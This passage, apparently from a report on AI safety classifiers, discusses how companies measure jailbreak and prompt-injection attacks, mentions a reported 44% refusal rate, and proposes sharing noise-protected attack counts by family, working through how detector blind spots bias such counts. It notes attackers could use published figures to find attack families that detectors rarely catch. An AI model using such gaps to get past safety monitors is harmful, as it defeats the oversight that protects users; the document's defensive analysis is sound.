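Outsiders can't repeat these measurements because the logs are private, and both companies benefit from looking safe. Peer review helps only a little. The conference ICLR lists *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but its abstract there describes the two-classifier cascade as the production system, so the reviewers may not have seen the later results. The failures the companies report are more convincing than the successes, since neither company had an obvious reason to exaggerate a 44% refusal rate or the number of attacks its probes missed.

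### Sharing attack statistics

Companies could share some of what they learn without publishing anyone's prompts. Each could count attacks by family, month and channel, add random noise to protect individual users, and send the totals to a common body. Other developers could use these totals to reweight recall, estimate the share of attacks from new families, and date each family's first appearance.

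The noise would hide rare families. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hardly affect a count of 5,000, but it could easily obscure a count of 13, the number of attempts to extract secrets that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Protecting people who send many attacks would take more noise. Companies would also have to apply the same taxonomy in the same way.

A harder problem is that companies can count only the attacks they notice. Suppose a company receives 100 role-play attacks and 100 hidden instructions, and its detector catches 90 of the role-play attacks and 30 of the hidden instructions. Role-play would then make up 75% of the attacks in its log. Weighting the detector's recall on each family by that family's share of the log gives an overall recall of 0.75, although the true figure is 0.60. The company could correct the counts by dividing each one by the detector's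 recall on that family, measured in a separate test, but this fails for any family the detector misses completely.

Totals also don't include the wording and format of attacks, which developers need to train detectors. If a company shared a description of a new family and a few artificial examples, other companies could generate their own variants. Attackers might use detailed public figures to find the families that detectors rarely catch, so companies might reasonably publish broad categories and share the details only with other defenders.
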